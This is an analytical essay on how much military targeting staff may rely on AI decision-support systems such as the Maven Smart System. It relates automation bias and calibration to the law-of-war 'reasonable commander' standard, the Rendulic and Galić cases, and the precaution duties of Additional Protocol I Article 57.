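# Reasonable Reliance on AI in Military Operations: How Professional Norms Form and How They Relate to the Law of War

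## Machine advice in military targeting, and what a norm of reasonable reliance would be

Military targeting means selecting and ranking what an armed force may attack, and matching each target with a weapon or some other response. Intelligence analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders share this work. In recent years they have also used AI decision-support systems, which provide predictions, rankings or recommendations but formally leave the decision to people. One system might mark a vehicle in a drone video as a missile launcher, and another might sort two hundred possible targets by importance.

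Whoever receives a machine's output has to decide how much to check before acting on it. Reliance means acting on that output without independently confirming that it is right. Some reliance is unavoidable, because software would save analysts no work if they redid everything it did. But an analyst who checks too little may help to kill people because of a labelling error. Armed forces are still working out, partly in writing and partly by habit, how much a competent person checks.

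Computers were used to aid targeting long before the current systems. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same answer and a user can trace why. Newer systems find statistical patterns in large amounts of data, and users often cannot trace how they reach an output. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang also warn against reading too much into the word "support", since the software can weaken a person's role in a decision as well as help it.

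### How a target is chosen, and where the software comes in

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the US manual on joint targeting, divides targeting into six phases, from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the strike. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026. Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's reading of internal documents, reports that the new version opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The 2018 text is still a usable guide to the basic steps.

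The main US example of the software is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017. Much of what the public knows about it comes from *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

Targeting starts with data such as drone video, satellite and ground radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult these on disconnected terminals, sometimes carrying printouts from one to another. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said his people had spent 97 percent of their time getting the data together and 3 percent analysing it. Maven puts the sources on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources, and the number has since grown. Computer-vision models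 scan the imagery and draw a yellow box around anything they identify as a possible target. Analysts begin to rely on the system at this point, because they look where the boxes are and may never look at an object the models missed.

Staff then nominate an object as a possible target and open an electronic folder for the intelligence and legal information on it. In Maven, a user can go straight from a yellow box to a proposed target. According to a former technology chief of the programme, large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can also find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

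The US manual divides verification into two parts, vetting and validation. In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether the object is what the folder describes. This step is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would overload the agencies. Validation is a check that the target fits the commander's guidance, the rules of engagement (orders on when and how forces may use force) and the law of armed conflict, which many sources call international humanitarian law. Staff also keep a no-strike list of protected places such as hospitals and schools. At this stage, Maven presents its labels for a person to confirm or reject. CSIS judges that this speeds decisions up "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no accuracy figures to support that.

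The commander of the joint force approves a ranked list of targets. By then, specialists have estimated the likely harm to civilians, but under the manual a commander may not decide on the basis of that estimate alone. Maven proposes and ranks the aircraft or weapons that could carry out a strike, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel. It also sends the request up the chain of command, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

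The strike itself follows a shorter sequence, which US forces call find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. At the "fix" step, someone must positively identify the target from its observed characteristics. Maven's users can order the strike, watch the result and store damage reports in the same interface. People watching the result can see that a building has collapsed, but they are less likely to notice that it was the wrong building if they share the mistaken belief of those who chose it.

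Planned targets may spend weeks in development, while forces often handle targets of opportunity within a day and sometimes within minutes. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the same general rigour for both but accept less detail for targets of opportunity. They consider a target ready when "sufficient target intelligence exists" to meet the operational and legal requirements, and their manual lets the people doing the work decide how much is sufficient.

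Joining the steps together also changes what the last person in the chain decides. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that the work had previously run across eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. That was slow, but it meant that several people handled each detection, and any of them might have noticed a mistake. In the International Committee of the Red Cross report *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the researcher Arthur Holland Michel argues that merging many steps into one output can leave the user deciding only whether to rely on the system.

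### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known figure for Maven's effect on staffing comes from Probasco. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the system through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Using it, the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than two thousand in the 2003 cell.

Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise in June 2023. The interviewees are anonymous. Probasco gives no measure of "performance", such as targets per hour, time per target or errors, so an outsider cannot repeat the comparison. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war. At least 21 companies worked on the software, some with engineers sitting next to the soldiers,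 and it isn't clear whether the twenty includes any of those engineers.

Later sources report the figure differently. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for a hundredfold cut in the *time* needed to target accurately, which appears to be the ratio of the two staffs' sizes misreported as a ratio of speeds. The news site Hvylya, summarising The Economist, gives a figure of one-tenth of the manpower, but for planning an operation on the scale of the Iraq war, which is a different task.

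It probably now takes far fewer people to process the same number of targets. The comparison gives no evidence on whether they make fewer mistakes, and there is little public evidence from combat either. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the 2026 war with Iran.

The smaller staff matters more for reliance than the speed record does. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. If twenty people split those decisions evenly, with one person handling each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

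### Law, policy and professional norms

Three kinds of standard govern how someone uses those seconds, and they differ in who makes them and what follows from a breach.

The law of war binds states and individuals whether or not their superiors agree. It comes from treaties and customary international law, which arises from practices that states generally follow and accept as legally required. The test for an attack decision is what a reasonable commander would have decided with the information available at the time. According to a CNN report carried by KTVZ, the law holds commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI.

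Policy consists of the doctrine, directives and standing procedures that an armed force or alliance writes for its own members. Leaders can rewrite it, and it often allows exceptions. US commanders must follow the targeting manual except when, in their own judgement, "exceptional circumstances dictate otherwise". Allies' policies also differ. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) calls for a gender adviser to review targets before validation, but the United States entered a reservation and has its intelligence, operations and legal staff do the review. Another US reservation shows that policy can be hard to separate from law. The NATO text includes a presumption that, in case of doubt, a normally civilian object is not contributing to military action. The United States rejected that sentence on the ground that customary law contains no such presumption.

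A professional norm is an expectation, shared within an occupation and often unwritten, about how a competent member should act. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly describe norms as "standards of appropriateness" that appear and change in practice. Suppose that experienced analysts in a targeting cell always open a second video feed before they confirm a yellow box. No regulation requires this, but colleagues will criticize a newcomer who skips it and may stop trusting the newcomer's work. If the cell is in a hurry for a month and nobody opens the second feed, the expectation can disappear without anyone amending a document.

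### The questions a norm would answer

A norm of reasonable reliance would specify which machine outputs a competent member of a targeting team should accept, what check should come first, who should do it, and how quickly.

A contributor to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, described in 2026 what it is like to work without a norm of reasonable reliance. An Australian commander receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI model, with a confidence score of 0.94 (the system's estimate of how likely its output is to be correct). The commander has ninety seconds to decide, and the legal officer gets thirty of them. The same law applies to both allies, but their policies are worded differently, and published Australian doctrine sets no standard for AI recommendations. So the commander improvises a procedure, asking over the radio whether the team is working to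 the ally's standard or its own. The strike goes well, which the contributor attributes to luck.

Whether to accept an output depends a good deal on what kind it is. A ranking of aircraft by fuel load is arithmetic that someone can redo. "This is a truck" is a factual claim that a second image may settle. "This truck is a lawful target" is a legal judgement, and the ICRC holds that people must make it themselves and that relying on a single system's output is unlikely to be enough. The article in The Cove also proposes that teams flag any recommendation that comes from a partner's system, a recently updated model or training data of unknown origin. The flag would change what the team has to document and review afterwards, but it would not stop the strike.

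The obvious way to check the output is to compare it with another source. This works only if the source is independent, and in a system that fuses 179 feeds, a user may not easily see whether two confirmations come from the same old database entry. One question in the Australian proposal addresses this directly by asking whether the target is lawful based on verification the team holds "independent of the AI".

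The proposal gives the legal officer five such questions to ask the commander, and requires a second officer to approve strikes above some threshold of expected civilian harm. It leaves each unit to make the hard decisions, which are the threshold, the second officer's rank and the longest acceptable delay. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported critics' warnings at a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate targets. A second officer who has only ten seconds to decide adds little scrutiny.

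### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants. For example, an analyst might confirm a box labelled "launcher" even though the drone video next to it shows a water tanker. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of commission, like this one, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alert.

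Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject automated advice even when it is sound. According to Kahn and colleagues, the USS Vincennes's combat system correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

A norm aimed only at over-reliance will tend to produce under-reliance, and vice versa. People who learn to distrust the machine will also distrust it when it warns that the aircraft is an airliner or that the building is a school. If they learn instead that it is usually right, they will stop looking, and the research that Kahn and colleagues review suggests that steady accuracy makes this worse, since people caught fewer errors when the automation was constantly reliable than when its accuracy varied. A norm might address both problems by requiring less checking before acting on a machine's advice to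 hold fire than before acting on its advice to shoot. This also carries a risk, since a crew that holds fire because of a false "civilian" label can lose its ship.

The aim is calibration, meaning that a person's trust in the system matches its accuracy. The soldiers Probasco interviewed seem to have moved towards this by using the system. At first many doubted that AI had any use for artillery. Later they worked with it routinely but switched off algorithms when they noticed the accuracy falling. This is a small piece of evidence, and most units won't have developers on hand to fix problems, as this one did.

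No treaty or court has set a norm of reasonable reliance for AI decision-support systems. The norm is still forming, among a fast-growing number of users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Stanley said that operational users "reconstruct" the process they receive.

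## The reasonable commander as a legal standard

The phrase "reasonable commander" does not appear in the Geneva Conventions. Judges and lawyers developed the standard after 1945, borrowing from the "reasonable person" standard that domestic courts use to decide whether someone was negligent. They rely mostly on three texts: a judgment from Nuremberg, a report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia and a judgment on the siege of Sarajevo. Each text words the standard differently, so someone who acted on an AI system's mistaken advice could be judged differently under each.

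### Finnmark, Yugoslavia, Sarajevo

In autumn 1944 General Lothar Rendulic commanded a German army in Lapland. Finland, until then Germany's ally, made a separate peace with the Soviet Union on 3 September and gave German troops fourteen days to leave. Two of Rendulic's three corps had to fight their way out over about 1,000 kilometres of poor roads, which took three months. In October Germany recalled his four best divisions, about half his strength. Soviet forces could follow by land or come ashore behind him, and cold and short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. Rendulic expected pursuit, so his troops removed most of the population of the Norwegian province of Finnmark and destroyed its houses, bridges and ports. The Soviet army pursued him less than he had feared.

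A US military tribunal at Nuremberg tried Rendulic and other generals in the Hostage case of 1947 and 1948. The UN War Crimes Commission's report of the case, *The Hostages Trial*, reproduces the key passages of the judgment. The judges were convinced that "when viewed in retrospect, the danger did not actually exist". But they held that they had to judge the situation as it had appeared to Rendulic, and asked whether he had acted "within the limits of honest judgment". They acquitted him of the Finnmark charge.

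The ruling was fairly narrow. The Finnmark charge concerned property, and the judges found no evidence of deaths directly due to the evacuation. The Hague Regulations of 1907 allow an army to destroy enemy property when the necessities of war urgently require it, so the rule left room for a mistake about necessity. The same judges refused to accept military necessity as an excuse for killing hostages, and wrote that armies must follow the law even if it means losing a war. Later lawyers applied the Finnmark reasoning to attacks expected to kill civilians.

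Historians have also questioned the factual basis for Rendulic's acquittal. Bones and Hatlehol (2024), in *The Inclusion of Finnmark's Devastation and Forced Evacuation Charge in Hostage*, point out that the main Nuremberg tribunal had convicted his superior, Alfred Jodl, on the same facts 500 days earlier. They conclude that Rendulic's judges did not consider all the available information. Their chapter appears in *Honest Errors?* (eds. Hayashi and Lingaas, 2023), which reappraises the "no second-guessing" rule that grew out of the acquittal. States have nevertheless built that rule into their law and military teaching.

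The second text is a 2000 report to the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, by a committee that considered whether NATO's 1999 bombing campaign called for criminal investigation. Paragraph 50 deals with proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated. The committee found the extreme cases easy: nobody may bomb a refugee camp just because people there knit socks for soldiers, and a farmer ploughing nearby does not protect an ammunition dump from attack. For cases in between, it doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh civilian lives against military advantage in the same way. The committee suggested that the values applied must be those of the "reasonable military commander".

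That language is tentative, the report is advisory, and the paragraph cites no authority for the choice. Later readers have sometimes taken more from it. For example, Klaudia Klonowska's *Designing for Reasonableness* (Lieber Institute, 2024) treats a commander's doctrine, combat experience and national military history as factors that the committee thought relevant to reasonableness. The committee's report gives them as reasons why competent commanders will sometimes disagree.

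The third text is the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial judgment on a general who commanded Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo for almost two years. To test proportionality, the judges imagined a "reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position who made reasonable use of whatever information there was, and asked whether that person could have foreseen excessive harm to civilians. The judges wrote "person" where the NATO committee had written "commander". They also made the use of information part of the test, so a commander who has good intelligence but uses it badly can fail.

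The texts deal with different questions. The judges in Rendulic considered whether a danger had seemed real, and those in Galić considered how many casualties someone should have expected. AI decision-support systems now give advice on such matters of fact and forecast. The NATO committee instead considered how much weight a life should have against a military gain.

### Judging without hindsight

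A court applying the standard judges the decision as of the moment the commander made it. The exact moment can matter a great deal, as it did in one incident that the ICTY committee reviewed. On 12 April 1999 a NATO aircraft attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. According to General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, the pilot was watching the aim point on a screen of about five inches and saw movement less than a second before impact. The bomb hit a passenger train. The pilot circled back and aimed at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and the second bomb hit it too. At least ten people died.

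On Clark's account, the pilot had seen no train when he released the first bomb, and a court may not hold the train's arrival against him. He knew a train was on the bridge when he released the second bomb, so the question is where he should have expected it to be. The committee counted the attack among the five most problematic incidents but thought none of them required an investigation.

Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, explains in *Humanitarian Regulation of Hostilities* (2018) why the law avoids hindsight. If critics judge attacks by their results, they condemn a careful commander whose precautions failed and overlook a careless one who happened to hurt nobody. They also give the enemy a reason to keep civilians close to its weapons. Corn's example is a US strike on an Iraqi bunker where more than two hundred civilians were sheltering. He considers the decision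 reasonable given what the commanders knew, though they faced condemnation for it.

This is a good argument against judging a single attack by its death toll, but results can still be evidence. The ICTY judges in Galić accepted that some apparently disproportionate attacks may support an inference that the attacker was actually targeting civilians. A unit whose strikes repeatedly kill more people than it forecast also has evidence that its forecasts are too low, and that evidence is part of the information available for the next strike.

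The standard also leaves a margin of discretion. *Reframing the Proportionality Principle* quotes Aharon Barak, an Israeli Supreme Court judge, who wrote that the court asks only whether a reasonable military commander *could* have made the decision. If so, the court does not substitute its own view. There is usually a range of reasonable decisions, although Corn's description of the test as a comparison with what a reasonable person *would* have decided suggests only one. Given the same target folder, one commander might strike at once, another might wait for the street to empty, and a third might call the strike off, and a court could find all three reasonable.

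In the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial chamber tried to narrow the range of reasonable judgments with a 200-metre rule, under which shells that landed farther than that from a military target counted as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeals chamber rejected the rule in 2012. Corn thinks the appeals chamber was right because too much varies between attacks, though he concedes that a fixed test might have been more predictable.

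For Corn, perhaps the most important open question is how much information a commander needs before an attack is reasonable. Without an answer, he argues, criminal findings will remain "inherently arbitrary". He proposes a sliding scale modelled on US search-and-seizure law, in which the tactical situation determines how much information is enough. A planned strike would need more support than a snap decision under fire. A norm of reasonable reliance has to settle the same question for machine outputs, and the courts have mostly left that question unanswered.

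### Honest belief and reasonable belief

An honest belief is one that a person really holds, while a reasonable belief is one that a competent person could hold on the evidence. Rendulic's judges used the word "honest", but they also found that conditions were sufficient to support his conclusion, which is partly a test of the evidence. Canada's 1992 manual combines the two by referring to the "honest judgement" of commanders, based on information reasonably available to them, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Command and Control* (Trabucco and Larsen, 2025), a study of AI in the Danish armed forces. The ICTY judges in Galić went further towards an objective test. They held that nobody may attack a person when it is not reasonable, in the attacker's circumstances, to believe that the person is a combatant.

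Whether the law requires an honest belief or a reasonable one matters greatly for reliance on machines, because automation bias produces sincere mistakes. An analyst who confirms the label "launcher" on a picture of a water tanker believes the label. If honest belief were enough, nearly every case of over-reliance would be excusable. A reasonableness test lets a court ask why the analyst believed the label.

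Attacking on an unreasonable belief breaches the law, but it is not always a crime. The crime in Galić was attacking civilians "wilfully", which the judges read to include recklessness, meaning accepting that a result is possible without being certain of it, but not ordinary negligence. An analyst who knows that the software often confuses tankers with launchers and confirms the label without looking may therefore be reckless. An analyst who never thought about errors is probably only negligent, which gives an officer worried about prosecution a reason not to ask about error rates.

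Another sentence in the judgment makes that a risky strategy. The prosecution must show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians and, in case of doubt, that no reasonable person could have believed they were combatants. The words "or should have been aware", which a summary published by the ICTY omits, could decide the case of an analyst who never opened the evidence on the next screen.

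### Whose sense of proportion counts

In March 2015, two online surveys that asked the public to judge hypothetical attacks set off an argument among lawyers. Laurie Blank, Geoffrey Corn and Eric Jensen objected to them in Just Security's *Surveying Proportionality*. Janina Dill, who was running one of the surveys, replied in *"Proportionate" Collateral Damage and Why We Should Care About What Civilians Think*.

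Blank, Corn and Jensen argued that outsiders see only one side of the balance. They see photographs of the dead but almost nothing of what an attack achieved, so an untrained observer is likely to undervalue it. The surveys gave a target and a number of civilian casualties, and asked for a yes or no. Most commanders, the three wrote, would answer that they needed to know more: what the target is worth to the wider operation, how civilians move through the area, how far each weapon's blast carries and whether another chance to strike will come. Commanders also need a rule they can apply at the time of the attack. They can estimate casualties before a strike, but they cannot know how the public will react to pictures of it a week later.

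The Opinio Juris response *So How Do We Assess Proportionality?* (2015) accepted much of this, including that people looking back tend to overweight actual casualties and underweight the advantage the commander anticipated. But it objected to the claim that nobody can meaningfully assess an attack afterwards without full knowledge of the circumstances.

Dill accepted that real decisions have more context than her scenarios, but argued that a moral judgement remains after a commander has considered all of it. Suppose everyone agrees that a strike will destroy a command post and kill six people next door. Someone still has to decide whether the post is worth six lives, and knowledge of weapons does not settle that. According to Dill, soldiers themselves often say that this judgement is not technical, and she traces it to "our most basic moral commitments". In some forces, civilian politicians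 make the decision. Societies do not leave other moral questions that require specialist knowledge to specialists alone. If only soldiers could judge, civilians would give up responsibility for what armies do in their name, and commanders would have to bear it alone.

The three critics then narrowed their claim in Just Security's *A Reply to Janina Dill*, denying they had ever meant that only military experts may evaluate war. One of them had never served in the military, and they accepted that civilian judges have an important role. They opposed using public perceptions to decide whether an attack was lawful or criminal, but saw no significant difference between Dill's account of how to assess legality and their own.

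Dill is more persuasive than her critics about weighing lives, but not about facts and forecasts. The NATO committee's suggestion therefore looks odd, since it assigned the weighing of lives to military commanders, whose expertise helps least with that part of the judgement. Adams, writing in a law journal, gives another reason for caution, citing a growing body of research that suggests holding power may affect a person's tolerance of risk and capacity for empathy. But Adams also reports that most practitioners think commanders struggle with factual certainty more often than with proportionality. If they are right, operational experience matters in most of the decisions where a machine's output is at issue.

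The experience has to be relevant, however. Twenty years of watching drone video will help an officer recognise a tanker, but the officer won't learn from it how often a model that the developers updated last month mistakes a tanker for a launcher.

### Analysts, agencies and images

Both sides in that exchange had in mind a person who looks at the facts and decides. But by the time facts reach a commander, other people have selected and interpreted them. Asaf Lubin has therefore proposed a "reasonable intelligence agency" standard. As Klonowska summarises his argument, it is more appropriate to hold the intelligence analyst to a standard of reasonableness than the commander.

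Lubin's idea is attractive because it places the duty where many mistakes begin. If an analyst accepts a wrong label and writes it into a target folder, a commander can read the folder carefully and still be wrong. But the commander could then blame the analyst, and the analyst could blame the agency's procedures, so that no one is held responsible. An agency can change its procedures and a state can pay compensation, but neither can be imprisoned. The idea therefore works better as an addition to the commander's responsibility than as a replacement for it.

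According to Klonowska, Shiri Krebs showed that aerial visuals can significantly influence how commanders perceive targets, and so what it means for them to be "reasonably certain" that a target is lawful. The bridge attack is a plausible example. When Clark replayed the cockpit video for journalists, he told them to concentrate on the aim point, as the pilot had, so they would understand how the pilot had failed to notice the train.

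Krebs's work raises a difficulty for any test based on a hypothetical commander, because that commander would be looking at the same screen. If an image misleads nearly everyone, the resulting belief is reasonable under the usual test, however often it is wrong. Improving the test will not help much, because the people who can prevent the mistake are those who choose the sensors and displays. Klonowska makes a similar argument about software.

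### Information the commander never saw

Rendulic lacked information because his aircraft could not fly, whereas a commander today may lack it because the software did not show it. Suppose a system marks a vehicle as a launcher and displays one image with a confidence score of 0.94. The system also has video from the day before of the same vehicle delivering water, but it has ranked that video as irrelevant and nobody has opened it. The commander orders a strike, which kills the driver. Lawyers could disagree about whether the video was "available".

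On the narrowest reading, the reasonable commander standard considers only the information the commander had. Dorsey (2025), in a footnote to *Proportionality under Pressure*, says the standard requires a reasonable, good-faith assessment based on information "known to" the commander. This protects a commander who had ninety seconds to decide and one screen to consult. But it also means an armed force could make its commanders' decisions easier to defend by showing them less. Dorsey does not argue for that result, and is mainly concerned that AI systems narrow the space for human judgement.

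Klonowska interprets the information available at the time most broadly, as everything the algorithm had access to and used to make its selection. The water video would probably count, since the system had at least processed and ranked it. This test is too severe for one commander, because nobody can review 179 feeds before a strike, and it would come close to the strict liability that Corn warns against. The test makes more sense for the state or the intelligence agency, which chose the system and decided what it would display.

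The phrase "reasonably available", which both Corn and the Canadian manual use, falls between the two. On this reading, a court asks what a competent commander would have looked for in the time he had. The Hostage case offers some guidance in a part that is cited less often than Rendulic's acquittal. Several of the generals said they had not known about killings by their troops. According to *The Hostages Trial*, the judges answered that a commander cannot ordinarily deny knowledge of reports that reached his headquarters, whether he read them or not. If a report was plainly inadequate, he had to demand a better one. The judges said that one defendant, Walter Kuntze, could not claim immunity for not knowing "that which he is obliged to know".

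If the display had shown a warning that other evidence conflicted with the label, a commander who ignored the warning would look much like a general who left his reports unread. The commander's position would be stronger if the system had given no sign of the conflict, but a prosecutor could still argue that a score given without sources is an inadequate report that a commander should send back.

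The analogy is limited. Those generals governed occupied territory and had months to read reports that staff had written for them. Raw video in a database has not been reported to anyone. People in the chain also have duties that software lacks. According to a report discussed in a Just Security article on doubt, those carrying out an attack must pass on any facts that they believe could affect the proportionality assessment. A ranking algorithm has no such beliefs. It applies a cut-off that someone set in advance, and facts ranked below it are not passed on.

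Trabucco and Larsen recommend that Danish commanders receive enough information about a system's training, testing and risks to meet the standard. In their view, a commander who comes to reasonably doubt the system's reliability must stop using it, even if higher headquarters has ordered its use. Commanders can learn about the system before an operation, when they have time. But they can't tell from a general error rate which vehicle is the tanker, so knowing the rate does not replace the separate legal duty to verify the target. A commander who had read that the system confuses tankers with launchers also could not plead ignorance of that risk after a mistake.

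Trabucco and Larsen also expect that people will demand more certainty as the systems improve. They think this could make some commanders too cautious and others too trusting. A future court might then find it unreasonable to strike on evidence that would have satisfied an earlier court, only because better evidence had become easier to get.

Whichever reading a court adopts, it will need a record of what information the system held, what it displayed and when. Klonowska expects much of this to be inaccessible to anyone examining a strike afterwards. Without that record, the court would have little evidence except the commander's account of what he or she believed, which could support a finding of honesty but would do little to show whether the belief was reasonable.

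## What the duty of precaution requires of someone using a machine's output

A commander can reasonably believe that a building is a barracks and still break the law if the people planning the attack skipped a check they could have made. The duty to take precautions is separate from the reasonable commander test, although reasonableness also helps determine which checks a court will expect. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, states the duty most fully.

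### The duties in Article 57

The article begins with a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians during military operations. This duty applies before anyone has picked a target, so it plausibly covers testing a decision-support system and keeping its data up to date. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a page in the legal toolkit of a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, describes constant care as an obligation of conduct, which means that an armed force must make a proper effort but does not have to guarantee the result. It must try harder when the risk to civilians is higher.

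The other duties apply to those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose weapons and tactics that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, for example by using a smaller bomb or hitting an office at night. They may not go ahead if they expect excessive civilian harm. They must give civilians effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must pick the one that endangers civilians least.

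Attackers must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, so they must keep checking after approval. For example, a market might open next to the target two hours after a commander approves a strike, and someone has to be watching to notice it. Software could help by comparing new video with the images the commander relied on and flagging changes, but only if the warning reaches someone who can stop the strike.

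Although an analyst who confirms a yellow box does not decide on an attack, and lawyers could argue about whether the analyst "plans" one, the commander's duty of precaution covers the analyst's work. The committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system" and direct forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, cites that passage to argue that the duty to verify covers every stage at which a mistake could put a civilian on a target list.

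### Which rules bind the United States, Israel and Iran

None of the three is a party to the Protocol. The United States signed it on 12 December 1977, according to Chatham House, but never ratified it. Iran also signed without ratifying, and Israel did neither. Customary international law still binds all three, and Wolf thinks it probably includes the duty to verify targets, both in wars between states and against armed groups. A duty to take precautions existed before the Protocol, since a 1907 convention on naval bombardment required commanders to take all due measures to limit the harm to an undefended town.

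Some details of the duty are in dispute. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual requires feasible precautions but, according to Human Rights First's *Weak Spots for Human Rights Protections*, rejects any customary duty to choose whichever of two equally valuable targets would put civilians in less danger.

The US position on doubtful cases has changed. The original 2015 manual denied that customary law contains a presumption of civilian status, and the US reservation to NATO's doctrine does the same. The manual's 2023 amendments, discussed in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), direct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives. Under the amendments, an analyst who sees no sign of civilians at a site still needs positive evidence that the site is a military objective.

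Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* points out that the manual describes both precautions the law requires and further ones that US forces often take by choice. The distinction affects how serious it is to skip a check. If opening a second video feed is one of the further precautions, an analyst who skips it has broken a policy or a professional norm but perhaps not the law.

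### What "feasible" means

A precaution is feasible if it is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, counting both humanitarian and military considerations. An armed force may therefore consider the burden of a check, which most rules of war do not allow. Wolf notes that a state can't defend a deliberate attack on civilians by saying that sparing them would have been too burdensome. But it can forgo a precaution that would slow an operation badly, endanger its own troops or let too many real targets escape.

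Wolf considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantage, and adds that this comparison need not use the same test as proportionality. Human Rights First considers the US version of the feasibility standard far too flexible, because the military can probably drop any precaution that is riskier, more expensive or less convenient.

Planners may skip a check that is not feasible, but they still need sufficient grounds to treat the target as military, and the expected harm still must not be excessive. If they lack those grounds, they must hold fire, even if there was no time to check.

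### Where mistakes enter

Wolf divides the use of AI in targeting into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location.

Legal qualification means deciding which people or objects the force may lawfully attack. Staff can do this one target at a time ("this bridge") or for a whole class ("active members of armed group X"). A mistake about a class is the worst kind, because the force can carry out every later step correctly and still bomb civilians. Wolf found few concrete signs that states intend to use AI at this stage. Lawyers can check the reasoning and the evidence about the class, and the software's accuracy does not affect whether either is sound.

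Classification means deciding whether a particular person or object belongs to a class. Software rarely detects the fact that makes a target lawful, so it usually relies on proxies, which are features that tend to go with that fact. A uniform is also a proxy, because membership in the enemy's forces makes soldiers lawful targets, whatever they wear. In a conventional war between states, uniforms are nearly always reliable. Where fighters don't wear them, a system may combine many weak proxies, such as how often someone changes phones or addresses.

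In an illustration with made-up figures, Wolf supposes that 90 percent of the people who show all ten of a system's proxies belong to the armed group. Among people who show nine, the share falls to 80 or 75 percent, depending on which proxy is missing. Someone has to decide how many proxies are enough for a nomination. In another of Wolf's illustrations, requiring a full match makes 99 percent of the nominations correct but misses half of the real targets. Lowering the requirement finds more fighters but also puts more civilians on the list. Whoever sets that threshold has made a decision about precautions, perhaps months before the attack and without knowing anyone on the list.

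For Wolf, the first precaution is to find out how often the system is wrong, because nobody can judge what a further check is worth without knowing that. Suppose a check would halve the errors in a list of 1,000 nominations. If two in ten nominations are wrong, it removes 100 errors. If one in a hundred is wrong, it removes five. The delay it causes would clearly be worthwhile in the first case but may not be in the second.

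An analyst also needs to know what share of a system's nominations is wrong, and a general accuracy figure does not show that. Suppose a system scans 100,000 buildings, of which 200 are military. It finds all 200 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others, which is 998 buildings. Its supplier could truthfully call it 99 percent accurate, yet more than four in five of its nominations would be wrong.

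The last step is identification and location. Once the software has put a person or building on the list, someone must establish that the thing at the aim point is the thing on the list. In 1999 NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because it had mistaken the embassy for a different building. Wolf points out that soldiers who meet their target face to face usually need only one of the two steps, recognising either a member of the enemy force or a particular man they were sent to find. Both steps are needed when software classifies people from stored data, since it may label someone without knowing where he is. It may then locate him through another proxy, such as a phone he has since given to his brother. Rereading the evidence that he is a fighter cannot catch this kind of error, but a face match, recent imagery or a fresh check of the coordinates can.

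Errors add up across stages. If a system classifies correctly 95 percent of the time and locates correctly 95 percent of the time, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, it gets both right only about 90 percent of the time.

### A thousand sites

In a hypothetical case, a system nominates 1,000 sites for attack, 20 of which (2 percent) are civilian. The unit can choose between two checks.

| | Ten-minute check | Thirty-second check |
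|---|---|---|
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 10% |
| Analyst time for all 1,000 sites | about 167 hours | about 8 hours |
| Civilian sites left on the list | 4 | 18 |

The longer check takes about 158 more hours of work and removes 14 more civilian sites, or roughly eleven hours for each additional site. A unit with twenty analysts would need a little over eight hours for the longer check and 25 minutes for the shorter one.

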